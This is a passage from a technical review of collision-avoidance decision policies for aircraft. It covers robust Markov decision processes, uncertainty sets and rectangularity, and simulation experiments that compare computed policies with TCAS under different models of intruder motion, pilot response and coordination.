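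The lemma concerns a fixed policy, but designers also want to know how much they lose by optimising for the wrong model. Lobel and Parr put this loss at no more than twice the lemma's bound, because the chosen policy may look better in the model than it is and the truly best policy may look worse, each by at most the bound. For a policy that minimises only the NMAC probability, a 10% noise error gives a limit of $2 \times 0.61 = 1.22$, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

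*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument and splits the simulator's error into two parts. Response error occurs when the simulator gives the wrong reward for situations that really occur, and state-displacement error occurs when it predicts the wrong situations. In collision avoidance, the error is state displacement, because the definition of an NMAC is not in doubt but the intruder is not where the model predicts.

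### Planning for the worst model in a set

Designers who distrust their probabilities can choose a policy that performs acceptably under a whole set of them. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed this idea at about the same time. A robust MDP replaces the single next-state distribution for state $s$ and action $a$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of candidates. An imaginary opponent picks the candidate that is worst for own aircraft. With costs instead of rewards, the max-min equation in this literature becomes a min-max equation:

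$$J_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s')\, J_k(s') \Big].$$

The only change from ordinary value iteration is the maximum inside the minimum. In the earlier invented case, an alert cost 0.1 and the NMAC probabilities were 0.08 without an alert and 0.01 with a climb, so the optimal action was to stay silent. If the data show only that the first probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and the second between 0 and 0.02, the worst-case expected costs are 0.15 for silence and 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 for climbing, so the robust policy alerts.

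That example is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability may lie between a lower and an upper limit, as long as the probabilities for each action add up to 1. The worst case is easy to compute. The algorithm gives each next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that the verification programs PRISM and Storm already include this form of value iteration.

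Intervals on transition probabilities are convenient but often too wide, because they allow many probabilities to be at their limits at once, which sampling error rarely produces. In their conference paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that interval models may represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strong the evidence in the data is against a candidate distribution.

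Iyengar (2002), the technical report behind the 2005 article, includes a small test of how much performance a robust policy gives up. The policy had to decide when to stop a random process with 100 or 200 states. With sets built for 95% confidence, the robust policy's value on the estimated model was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. He calls the results preliminary, and they do not show how many extra alerts a robust collision avoidance policy would issue. Robust value iteration took nearly twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states, and almost five times as long with 2,000.

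The resulting guarantee is again conditional. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) state that when the set of possible transition probabilities is estimated from data, the policy achieves its promised worst-case value with at least the probability that the set contains the true probabilities.

### Rectangularity and its price

The min-max equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. Without this assumption, the computer could not find the worst case one state at a time.

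A two-state example illustrates this drawback. The intruder is either above or below own aircraft, and the encounter has two steps. From above, the intruder descends through own aircraft's altitude with probability $p$ and otherwise stays clear for the rest of the encounter. From below, it climbs back into own aircraft's path with probability $1-p$, causing an NMAC, and otherwise stays clear. The designers know only that $p$, which describes the intruder pilot's tendency to descend, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An alert at the start prevents the NMAC but incurs a penalty of 0.3, while a later alert comes too late to prevent it.

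The robust recursion starts from the end:

$$J(\text{below}) = \max_p\,(1-p) = 0.8, \qquad J(\text{above}) = \min\{0.3,\ \max_p\, p \times 0.8\} = \min\{0.3,\ 0.64\} = 0.3.$$

The robust policy therefore alerts. But the NMAC probability of 0.64 requires $p = 0.8$ in the first step and $p = 0.2$ in the second, which is possible only because rectangularity allows $p$ to take its worst value separately at each step. If the pilot's tendency stays the same throughout the encounter, the NMAC probability is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25. That is less than the penalty for an alert, so the alert is unnecessary.

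Iyengar illustrates the same problem with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The same unknown proportion governs both steps, but rectangularity allows it to differ between them, as though the second step used a different urn. Iyengar still considers rectangularity reasonable for many problems with a finite horizon, since the unknowns in different periods usually have independent sources. A collision encounter has a finite horizon, but the same pilot flies the intruder throughout, so the unknowns in different periods may not be independent.

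Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish an opponent who fixes the transition probabilities once from one who may change them at every step. Fixed probabilities suit most statistical data, but the resulting problem seems hard to solve. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore solve the varying case, whose worst-case cost is at least as high. If future costs are discounted, the gap between the two worst-case costs disappears over long horizons. Aircraft encounters are short and their costs are not discounted, so this result gives little reason to expect a small gap in collision avoidance.

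Without any rectangularity assumption, even computing the worst case of one given policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows, so no known algorithm handles all such problems efficiently. Ou and Bi give their own hardness proof in the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), while acknowledging that rectangular sets are conservative. The best policy may also depend on past states. In the example above, an intruder that has just descended probably has a high $p$ and is less likely to climb back, but a table indexed only by the present state cannot use that evidence. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that shared parameters naturally link the uncertainty in different states, and that the usual recursive equation then typically fails.

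Several authors have looked for a compromise. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes sets that link the probabilities across some of the states but not all. Another option, s-rectangularity, links the actions within each state but keeps the states independent. This is appealing for collision avoidance because an opponent that chooses the probabilities separately for each action, as the equation above allows, may make the intruder climb when own aircraft is advised to climb and descend when it is advised to descend, as if the intruder's pilot could read the advisory and wanted a collision. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the s-rectangular version as less conservative but harder to solve, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular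 Ambiguity Sets* (2026) offers faster methods for it.

However, the gain appears only if the policy picks its advisories at random. If the policy always advises a climb in a given state, the opponent can prepare for the climb under either version. Grand-Clément says that randomised policies are hard to explain to practitioners, and pilots and regulators would probably need a lot of persuading to accept them.

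### Wrong numbers and missing variables

So far the state has contained everything relevant, and only the probabilities were wrong. A noise level of 3 instead of 3.3 ft/s² is such a parameter error. Most of the assumptions in the table above leave out a relevant variable, such as the pilot's plan to level off. Two intruders in the same modelled state can then have different probabilities of future motion, so the process is not Markov in that state.

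A model can match how often each acceleration occurs in each second and still be badly wrong about such intruders. Suppose that, over four given seconds, one intruder in ten levels off by accelerating downward in each second, and the others fly straight. A downward acceleration then occurs in 10% of cases in every second, and a white-noise model can match that exactly. But the model assigns four in a row a probability of $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000, when the true probability is 1 in 10.

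Comparing only average frequencies makes $\varepsilon$ appear to be zero, so the simulation lemma does not reveal this error. The proof requires the distance to be small given everything that has happened so far. When an intruder is in the middle of a level-off, its next acceleration is almost certainly close to −8 ft/s². A bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s² gives less than 1% probability to the range from −9 to −7 ft/s², so $\varepsilon$ is above 0.99.

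Robust planning can in principle deal with this problem. Iyengar's definition lets the opponent choose each distribution based on the whole history. This freedom made the policy over-cautious, but it also extends the guarantee to intruders that follow a plan, provided that every distribution the plan produces, given the history, lies in the uncertainty set. If the probability of a downward acceleration can range from 0.05 to 0.15 instead of being exactly 0.1, the probability of four in a row is still at most $0.15^4$, or about 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times too low. To contain the plan itself, the interval has to run from 0 to 1, since an intruder that has begun to level off is certain to continue and one that flies straight is certain not to start. The robust policy then has to allow for any intruder levelling off with probability 1, and no longer uses the information that only one in ten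 does.

The set of possible next states can also be too small. VerticalCAS has no acceleration stronger than an eighth of g, so no reweighting of its three values produces a level-off at a quarter of g. Relative-entropy sets, one of the types that Nilim and El Ghaoui propose, have the same limitation, because they never give positive probability to an outcome that the reference model rules out. The designers have to add the missing manoeuvre to the model before any interval can include it.

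Two recent papers make it easier to derive uncertainty sets from data, but they do not remove this condition. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses interval MDPs for systems whose laws of motion are unknown. It derives the interval limits from data and guarantees convergence as the data grow. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the analysis to properties about the order of events, such as "every advisory is eventually followed by safe separation", and derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples. It also finds that if an interval includes zero but has a positive upper limit, so that a transition may or may not be possible, verification becomes a game against the opponent and needs a special class of automata. An interval wide enough to contain a hidden plan has these limits.

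More data can make the problem worse if the state omits the plan. With enough observations, the interval in the level-off example shrinks around 0.1 and the robust policy approaches the ordinary one, but the behaviour that causes the problem remains outside the uncertainty set.

The direct remedy is to add the plan to the state. With only three plans (continue, level off or reverse), the 2.14 million states of the 2010 problem would become 6.4 million, a manageable number to compute. But no sensor measures a pilot's plan, so the equipment would have to infer it from the track. QMDP would calculate values as if the true plan became known one second later, and would therefore undervalue a margin that protects own aircraft while the plan is still unclear.

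## Simulation experiments that change the intruder's motion

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to show how much a wrong motion model degrades performance in practice, so engineers measure this in simulation. They compute a policy from one model of how aircraft move and test it in encounters generated from another. Each experiment varies one of these two models and holds the other fixed.

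### The 2010 policy in radar-based encounters

The 2010 policy assumed head-on encounters in a vertical plane. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested it on 500,000 encounters from a model that Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to nine months of US radar data, in which aircraft also turn and change speed. The simulated sensor errors had standard deviations of 50 ft in range and 10° in bearing, and the intruder had no collision avoidance system. To apply the policy in three dimensions, the simulation calculated tau as distance divided by closing speed.

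Without any system, about one encounter in 321 ended in an NMAC, a probability of 0.00311. TCAS reduced this to 0.000172 and the computed policy to 0.000424, which gives the risk ratios reported earlier. Leaving out altimeter bias, the outcomes were:

| Outcome per 100,000 encounters | Computed policy | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, no NMAC | 86,900 | 48,900 |
| Unnecessary alert, no NMAC | 12,800 | 50,800 |
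| Alert that prevented an NMAC | 288 | 293 |
| NMAC without an alert | 6.25 | 0 |
| NMAC that an alert failed to prevent | 4.50 | 6.08 |
| NMAC that an alert induced | 8.45 | 3.56 |

Of the policy's 19.2 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, at most 12.95 could be due to its inability to strengthen or reverse an advisory. The other 6.25 happened without any advisory, so they must have other causes, such as the motion model, the treatment of sensor estimates as exact, or the penalty for alerting. Changing the advisory later might have prevented some of the 12.95. If it had prevented them all, the policy would have had fewer NMACs than TCAS, which had 9.64. The test doesn't show more precisely how much each cause contributed, because the two systems differed in several ways.

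The result also depends on the penalty for an alert, which was 0.1 times the penalty for an NMAC throughout. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected a lower alert penalty to reduce the risk, but did not test one in these encounters.

### The intruder that levelled off

Two of these causes combine in the encounter described earlier, in which the intruder levels off after a "descend" advisory. The policy advises the descent at 21 seconds because climbing or staying level has a higher expected cost. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, so own aircraft starts down at 26 seconds. The intruder begins to level off one second later, and the policy cannot change its advisory.

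TCAS also advised a descent through the intruder's altitude. Like the planning model, its straight-line forecast did not account for the level-off, which made the descent dangerous. However, TCAS strengthened the descent as the encounter developed, and the aircraft crossed safely. The other system's advisory was fixed, so its encounter ended in an NMAC.

TCAS failed in a different encounter that the policy resolved. Both aircraft were level until own aircraft began to climb at 22 seconds. At 25 seconds TCAS advised the pilot not to climb, and an NMAC occurred even though the pilot complied. The policy advised a descent at 23 seconds. Encounters that only the policy resolved made up about 0.008% of the total, slightly fewer than the 0.011% that only TCAS resolved.

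### Adding strengthening and reversal

In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) added the missing advisories to the policy, which could now strengthen a climb or descent from 1,500 to 2,500 ft/min or reverse its direction. They first kept the vertical-plane model but raised the noise from 1 to 3 ft/s², extended the planning horizon from 20 to 40 seconds and reduced the penalty for an alert to 0.01. The table grew to 8.7 million states.

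One of the head-on encounters closely resembles the 2010 failure. The intruder is climbing at about 1,100 ft/min when the policy advises a descent at 15 seconds, and it later levels off. At 23 seconds the policy advises a stronger descent, the pilot responds three seconds later, and the aircraft pass 396 ft apart vertically. The planning model still treats acceleration as white noise, so the level-off is as unexpected as before, but this time it leads to only one more advisory. This is a single encounter, and the noise level and the penalty for alerting had also changed.

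Plots of the best action in each state show that, when both aircraft are level, the policy advises a descent if the intruder is slightly above and a climb if it is slightly below. If they are at almost the same altitude, the alert comes later, once the intruder's track better indicates which way to go. If own aircraft is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min, the policy sometimes advises a climb even though the intruder is above, because there is too little time to turn the climb into a descent and pass below.

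Another plot shows the policy for the same climbing aircraft two seconds after a "descend" advisory. Depending on the intruder's altitude and the time left, the policy continues the advisory, ends it, strengthens it or reverses it to a climb, whereas the 2010 policy could only continue it.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then simulated a million encounters in which the aircraft moved as the planning model assumes. The new policy had 3 NMACs and TCAS had 169, although TCAS alerted in more encounters (994,317 against 690,406). The policy strengthened its advisories more often than TCAS (92,946 times against 40,470) but reversed them less often (9,569 against 197,315). These results are a baseline for the experiments that follow, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that they do not estimate performance in real airspace.

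### Varying the noise in the world and in the policy

The next experiments use a three-dimensional encounter model in which both aircraft accelerate at random horizontally and vertically. Each encounter starts about 40 seconds before closest approach, with the aircraft nearly head-on and on course to meet at almost the same altitude. Ground speeds range from 100 to 500 ft/s. The policy still comes from the vertical-plane model and calculates tau from distance and closing speed.

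The first experiment used a policy computed for vertical noise of 8 ft/s² and varied the simulated noise from 0 to 15 ft/s², with a million simulations at each level. At zero noise, every encounter would have ended in an NMAC without an advisory, and both the policy and TCAS alerted every time and prevented every NMAC. As the noise increased, some pairs of aircraft drifted apart without an advisory, so both systems at first alerted less often, but both also had more NMACs. The policy's alert rate was lowest at 8 ft/s², the noise level it was computed for. Above that level, the policy's performance declined but remained much better than that of TCAS.

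The simulation lemma is too loose to predict such a gradual decline. The total variation distance between normal distributions with standard deviations of 8 and 15 ft/s² is about 0.29. Over 40 seconds, the tighter bound is therefore $1 - 0.71^{40}$, which is almost 1 and excludes no outcome.

In the second experiment, the noise in the simulation stayed at 8 ft/s² while the noise in the planning model varied from 0 to 15 ft/s². More noise in the planning model led to more alerts and fewer NMACs, and NMACs were close to their minimum once the planning model's noise matched the true value. It is therefore safer to overestimate the noise than to underestimate it, and the main drawback is extra alerts.

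Exaggerated noise can also partly make up for manoeuvres that the planning model lacks. With noise of 8 ft/s², the intruder's position after 20 seconds has a standard deviation of about 413 ft. The level-off worked out earlier ends 544 ft below the forecast, or 1.3 standard deviations away. Three successive accelerations of −8 ft/s² or lower have a probability of about 1 in 250, compared with 1 in 20 million for noise of 3 ft/s². The policy then keeps a margin against something like a level-off, but it does so in every encounter, even when the intruder flies straight.

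The labels on the noise scale may not be exact. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos list the accelerations in their discrete approximation as zero and $\pm\sigma$, with a weight of 1/6 on each non-zero value. That gives a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or 4.6 ft/s² when the nominal value is 8 ft/s². The reconstruction by von Essen and Giannakopoulou uses $\pm\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$, which gives the full $\sigma$. If the 2011 program used the values as printed, the planning model and the simulated world matched at a different noise level from the one the labels indicate.

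### From white noise to radar-based motion

Changing the noise level leaves the structure of the model intact. For a harder test, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used the correlated encounter model, which draws the features of the two aircraft jointly. It is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, fitted to nine months of radar data. Sixteen variables, including airspace class, aircraft category and initial airspeed, determine how an encounter begins, and a second network changes the turn and vertical rates as the encounter proceeds.

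They also tried robust dynamic programming, the min-max method from the previous section. Their uncertainty set contained three white-noise models, with noise of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s², and the calculation used the worst of the three for each state and action. Which one is worst depends on the forecast. If a straight-line forecast has the aircraft meeting at the same altitude in 20 seconds, and own aircraft flies straight, the intruder has a 37% chance of ending up within 100 ft at a noise level of 4 and a 19% chance at a noise level of 8. If the forecast puts them 500 ft apart, the chances are 2.5% and 9.3%. The order reverses because noise tends to move the intruder off a collision course in the first case but can move it onto one in the second.

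The results on the correlated model were:

| Policy | Price of an alert | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary dynamic programming | 0.01 | 0.0875% | 93.2% |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.01 | 0.0295% | 96.3% |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.10 | 0.290% | 83.1% |

The ordinary policy had about one-thirteenth as many NMACs as TCAS at almost the same alert rate, although its planning model had a very different structure from the test model. The robust policy had only a third as many NMACs as the ordinary policy, even though the ordinary policy's figure was the best from a range of noise settings. The share of encounters with an alert was 3.1 percentage points higher under the robust policy, or about 53 extra alerts for each NMAC avoided. The designers weighted an alert at 0.01 of an NMAC, so they would accept up to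 100 extra alerts for each one avoided.

With the higher penalty, the robust policy alerted about 10% less often than TCAS. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say it could also reduce NMACs by an order of magnitude, but their figures show about a fourfold reduction.

The robust policy was also less sensitive to the noise level in white-noise encounters. The worst-case guarantee of robust dynamic programming covers only motion that the three white-noise models allow. The radar-based model is not one of them, so the improvement in its encounters is an experimental finding that does not follow from the theory.

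The test encounters were also much more dangerous than those in the 2010 test. TCAS alerted in 92.9% of them, compared with 51.1% in 2010, and its NMAC probability was more than 60 times higher. The figures can be used to rank the policies on these encounters, but not to estimate how often an NMAC would occur in service.

### Adding horizontal motion to the planning model

The next version of the policy was split into the vertical and horizontal tables described earlier, so it used a probability distribution for tau. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared three ways of estimating tau: a distribution computed in advance, a distribution from 100 trajectories sampled in flight, and a single value equal to distance divided by closing speed. They reduced the penalty for an alert to 0.001 and simulated a million white-noise encounters.

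| System | NMACs per million encounters | Alerts | Strengthenings | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with precomputed distribution | 2 | 540,113 | 39,549 | 1,242 |
| Policy with sampled distribution | 11 | 400,457 | 37,975 | 747 |
| Policy with single value | 1 | 939,745 | 26,485 | 129 |
| TCAS | 101 | 994,640 | 45,969 | 193,582 |

The difference between one and two NMACs in a million encounters is too small to be meaningful. But modelling horizontal motion clearly reduced alerts, by 43% compared with the single value, because the policy could recognise intruders likely to pass to one side.

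In one of these encounters, TCAS advised a climb after 4 seconds, reversed it to a descent 9 seconds later and strengthened the descent 3 seconds after that. The aircraft still passed 342 ft apart horizontally and 44 ft apart vertically. The computed policy did not alert until 17 seconds, when it advised a descent. The decision was close, with expected costs of 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no alert and 0.0113 for a climb. The intruder then began to descend more steeply, and at 20 seconds the policy reversed its advice. The pilot had not yet started the descent, so own aircraft climbed without descending first and passed the intruder with 595 ft of vertical separation.

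The plots of the best action also changed when Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos corrected the weakness in slow encounters mentioned earlier, where planning stopped too soon. They added five steps at $\tau = 0$, during which an advisory could still prevent an NMAC. The region where the policy alerts then extended to $\tau = 0$.

All of these encounters followed the laws of motion in the planning model. Later simulations in the same report also used the correlated model, and tested both perfect sensors and sensors with the errors of a real TCAS unit. For the policy with the precomputed distribution, the results were:

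| Encounter model | Sensors | NMACs per million: policy | NMACs per million: TCAS | Alerts: policy | Alerts: TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Perfect | 1.0 | 61.0 | 71.6% | 99.4% |
| White noise | TCAS | 29.0 | 75.4 | 75.1% | 99.4% |
| Correlated | Perfect | 60.6 | 154 | 11.6% | 46.6% |
| Correlated | TCAS | 69.8 | 143 | 20.1% | 50.3% |

With perfect sensors, the policy had 61 times fewer NMACs than TCAS in the white-noise world and 2.5 times fewer in the radar-based one. The first ratio is very uncertain because it rests on a single NMAC, and the penalty for an alert also differed, at 0.001 in the white-noise tests and 0.01 in the others. Still, most of the 61-fold advantage evidently depends on conditions that match the planning model. Realistic sensor errors alone reduced it to a factor of 2.6. The most realistic of the four comparisons combined these errors with the radar-based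 world, and there the policy had about half as many NMACs as TCAS and fewer than half as many alerts.

The reversal rates suggest that white-noise encounters also make TCAS look worse than it is. TCAS reversed its advisory in about 19% of the white-noise encounters in which it alerted, but in only about 0.6% of the correlated ones. Monitoring data cited by Kochenderfer and colleagues put the rate in real traffic at about 1%. Aircraft whose acceleration changes at random every second apparently make a straight-line forecast wrong far more often than real aircraft do.

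A more detailed model of horizontal motion did not make the policy safer in every respect. In the correlated encounters with realistic sensors, the policy that used a single value for tau had 34 NMACs per million, about half as many as the policy that used the full distribution. However, it alerted in 39.2% of encounters, compared with 20.1% for the full-distribution policy. With the chosen weighting of alerts against NMACs, the extra information led to fewer alerts rather than fewer NMACs. The full-distribution policy also relies on the intruder's measured bearing, the least accurate measurement. In white-noise encounters, large bearing errors gave this policy a wrong estimate of the intruder's direction, and it sometimes failed to alert. TCAS and the single-value policy were much less affected.

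### Planning with a richer or more cautious model

A table has to cover every state in advance, which restricts the planning model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search* (Wolf, 2009) avoids the table by planning during the encounter. The method represents uncertainty about the current situation with samples called particles. For each possible manoeuvre, it moves the particles forward in time, using a radar-based encounter model to predict the intruder's motion. It then searches sequences of manoeuvres and future measurements to a fixed depth, skipping branches that cannot improve on the best result so far. The intruder's predicted behaviour can therefore be as detailed as the encounter model.

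Wolf compared the method with TCAS in simulated encounters, with the same sensor errors for both. A higher penalty for an NMAC reduced the number of NMACs, but the number of particles limited the improvement. Such a limit is likely with sampling, because a small sample can miss rare manoeuvres. If an intruder has a 1% chance of making a certain manoeuvre, 100 particles will miss it 37% of the time, and the planner will then not allow for it. More particles improved performance but took longer to compute, and Wolf concluded that real-time use would need a more efficient program. The planner drew its predictions from the same airspace model that generated the test encounters, so the experiment does not show how well the planner performs when the model is wrong.

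*Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) describes a planner designed to be cautious rather than detailed. It has separate acceleration models for the intruder's horizontal and vertical motion, but it treats every intruder as though it were in the vertical plane along own aircraft's heading, so an intruder that would pass safely to one side can look like a threat. The planner also protects a zone around own aircraft of 1,000 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically, twice the NMAC distances. The penalties are 1,000 for a collision, 500 for entering the zone, and 0.1 for each step not flown level.

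The larger zone gives some protection against errors in the acceleration probabilities, because an intruder that deviates slightly from the forecast may enter the zone without causing an NMAC. Like the safety buffers in TCAS, it also leads to unnecessary manoeuvres. Temizer and colleagues wanted one method that would suit unmanned aircraft with radar, TCAS or cameras, and a cautious assumption about direction is easier to reuse with different sensors than a detailed model of turns.

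### Encounters that the test model does not generate

The true NMAC rate can be higher than the rate observed in a simulated sample. If a million independent encounters produce no NMACs, the true probability under the test model could still be as high as 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. With two NMACs, as in the three-dimensional test above, the limit is about 6.3 in a million. A larger sample lowers these limits, but only for encounters that the test model generates. It doesn't show what would happen if the intruder made a manoeuvre that the model cannot produce, or made one ten times as often as the model does.

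Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that radar recordings contain few NMACs, partly because TCAS prevents them. An encounter model must therefore generate most of its NMACs from behaviour observed in less dangerous encounters. If pilots behave differently when a collision is close, for example because they see the other aircraft and turn away, the model may not include that behaviour.

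One technique removes the sampling error and covers every starting state on the grid. Given a policy $\pi$ and a test model with transition probabilities $T$, it calculates the probability $M_k(s)$ of an NMAC within $k$ steps by repeating

$$M_k(s) = m(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, M_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $m$ is 1 in an NMAC state and 0 elsewhere, and $M_0 = 0$. This is value iteration without the choice of action, and $T$ need not be the model that produced the policy. The calculation took eight seconds for all 8.7 million states. Simulating each state separately would take about 17 years, even at one minute per state.

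Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos repeated the calculation with noise of 0, 8 and 15 ft/s² in the test model. As the noise increased, the region with a high probability of an NMAC grew and its edges blurred, but no isolated pockets of high risk appeared in the plots. They took this as evidence that the policy is robust across the whole state space.

Each of these maps still assumes one particular distribution of intruder motion. A low value at a state means that few of the possible paths from there lead to an NMAC, but the intruder may still follow one of them, as it did in the 2010 level-off. Although such failures were rare, once that intruder had levelled off, none of the policy's advisories could prevent the NMAC.

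## Simulation experiments with imperfect pilots and reacting intruders

The experiments in the previous section varied how the intruder moves, but they assumed that the pilot of own aircraft always responded on time and that the intruder never reacted. Other experiments vary the pilot's response and give the intruder its own collision avoidance system.

### Pilots who respond late

In 2011, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, replaced the fixed delay with a random one. In each second of a first advisory, a pilot who has not yet responded does so with probability $p = 1/6$. The delay follows a geometric distribution with mean

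$$\frac{1-p}{p} = 5 \text{ seconds}.$$

For later advisories $p$ is 1/4, which gives a mean of three seconds. These averages match the fixed delays, but individual delays vary widely. One pilot in six responds to the first advisory at once, and about one in six has not responded ten seconds later, since $(5/6)^{10} \approx 0.16$.

A geometric delay suits an MDP because the chance of a response does not depend on how long the pilot has waited. The state therefore needs no timer, only the advisory on display and the one the pilot is following. In the "quadratic" model, each can be any of six advisories or none, which makes 49 combinations. If the display changes from "descend" to "climb", a descending pilot keeps descending with probability 3/4 each second. The "linear" model has only 13 combinations, because a pilot who does not respond to the new advisory also stops following the old one.

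This simplification changes the policy. When two aircraft are level and the pilot of one is already following a "descend" advisory, the policy from the quadratic model reverses the advisory in more states than the policy from the linear model, to allow for a pilot who keeps descending for a few seconds. It also strengthens the descent in some states, which the linear policy never does. In the linear model, a pilot told to descend faster stops descending with probability 3/4, so strengthening rarely helps. Few real pilots would react like that, so the linear policy lacks this advisory only because the model was simplified to reduce the number of states.

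### Estimating whether the pilot is complying

The equipment cannot observe directly which advisory the pilot is following. It keeps a probability $b(r)$ for each response state $r$ and updates it every second from own aircraft's vertical rate, using Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(r') \;\propto\; p(v'_{own} \mid v_{own}, r') \sum_r T(r,a,r')\, b_{t-1}(r).$$

The sum predicts the new response state from the pilot model. The factor in front gives more weight to the states that best explain the observed change in vertical rate. The equipment then averages each action's cost over these probabilities, as it does for sensor errors.

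In one simulated encounter, the quadratic policy advised a descent at 19 seconds and strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The estimated probability of compliance reached 0.95 ten seconds after the pilot began to comply, and the aircraft passed 441 ft apart vertically. With TCAS, the first alert came six seconds later than the policy's, and an NMAC followed. Because the comparison is with TCAS, it does not show that a computed policy alerts earlier when its planning model uses a random delay instead of a fixed delay.

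Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that the estimate may become unstable if the pilot does something the model does not account for. Neither model includes pilots who manoeuvre against the advisory or respond with varying strength.

### Testing each policy with the wrong pilot

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed one policy for each pilot model and tested all three policies, and TCAS, with each type of pilot. They used 500,000 radar-based encounters, perfect sensors and an unequipped intruder. The numbers of NMACs per million encounters were:

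| Pilot in the simulation | Policy for fixed delay | Policy for linear model | Policy for quadratic model | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 57.8 | 58.6 | 72.8 | 113 |
| Linear model | 140 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 269 |
| Quadratic model | 93.1 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 206 |

The fixed-delay policy had 142% more NMACs with linear-model pilots than with the punctual pilots it was computed for. TCAS, which also assumes a fixed delay, had an almost equal percentage increase in NMACs. The linear policy's NMAC rate varied by less than a quarter across the three types of pilot. With punctual pilots, the linear policy was about as safe as the fixed-delay policy, given that the standard error averaged about 10% of each estimate.

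The linear policy's main drawback was that it alerted more often, in 12.9% of encounters compared with 11.5% for the fixed-delay policy. With linear-model pilots, this meant about 200 extra alerts for each NMAC avoided. The alert penalty of 0.01 would by itself justify only half as many, although the policy also avoided some strengthenings. Both probabilistic policies reversed their advisories two to five times as often as the fixed-delay policy, but never in much more than 0.1% of encounters. They strengthened advisories less often than the fixed-delay policy when the pilot was random and more often when the pilot was punctual.

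### Two systems that choose the same direction

When both aircraft carry the same policy, computed for an intruder that does not react, their advisories are usually compatible, because the upper aircraft climbs and the lower one descends. But two level aircraft at the same altitude are in the same state, and a policy assigns one action to each state. Both pilots therefore receive the same advisory, such as "climb", and the vertical separation stays at zero. Each advisory would have been optimal against an intruder that stayed level. Sensor errors can cause the same conflict when the altitudes differ slightly, because each system may estimate that its own aircraft is the higher one.

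TCAS prevents this with coordination messages, and ACAS X uses the same ones. An aircraft that selects a climb sends the other a "do not climb" message. The first to choose normally keeps its direction. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address must reverse. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) reports no known coordination failure in TCAS operation.

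Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared this method with a joint policy, which plans a pair of advisories on the assumption that both pilots will follow them. To limit the number of states, the joint policy always alerts both aircraft at the same moment. Without messages, each aircraft works out the pair from its own sensors and flies its own half. The results for 500,000 encounters between two equipped aircraft were:

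| Strategy | NMACs per million, perfect sensors | NMACs per million, TCAS sensors | Alerts (first aircraft), TCAS sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy, no messages | 7.67 | 165 | 29.7% |
| Joint policy, one aircraft dictates both advisories | not tested | 15.1 | 30.5% |
| Passive-intruder policy, no messages | 6.97 | 30.4 | 40.7% |
| Passive-intruder policy, compatible directions enforced | 2.70 | 6.77 | 40.7% |
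| TCAS | 12.0 | 13.7 | 51.2% |

The joint policy models an equipped intruder more accurately than the passive-intruder policy does. But with realistic sensors and no messages, it had by far the most NMACs, because it assumed the other aircraft would manoeuvre correctly, and that aircraft sometimes went the wrong way. The passive-intruder policy assumes no help from the intruder, so it alerts earlier, which may leave time to correct a bad choice. That assumption is false for these intruders, but it is conservative once messages keep the directions compatible.

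### Rules that correct for the passive intruder

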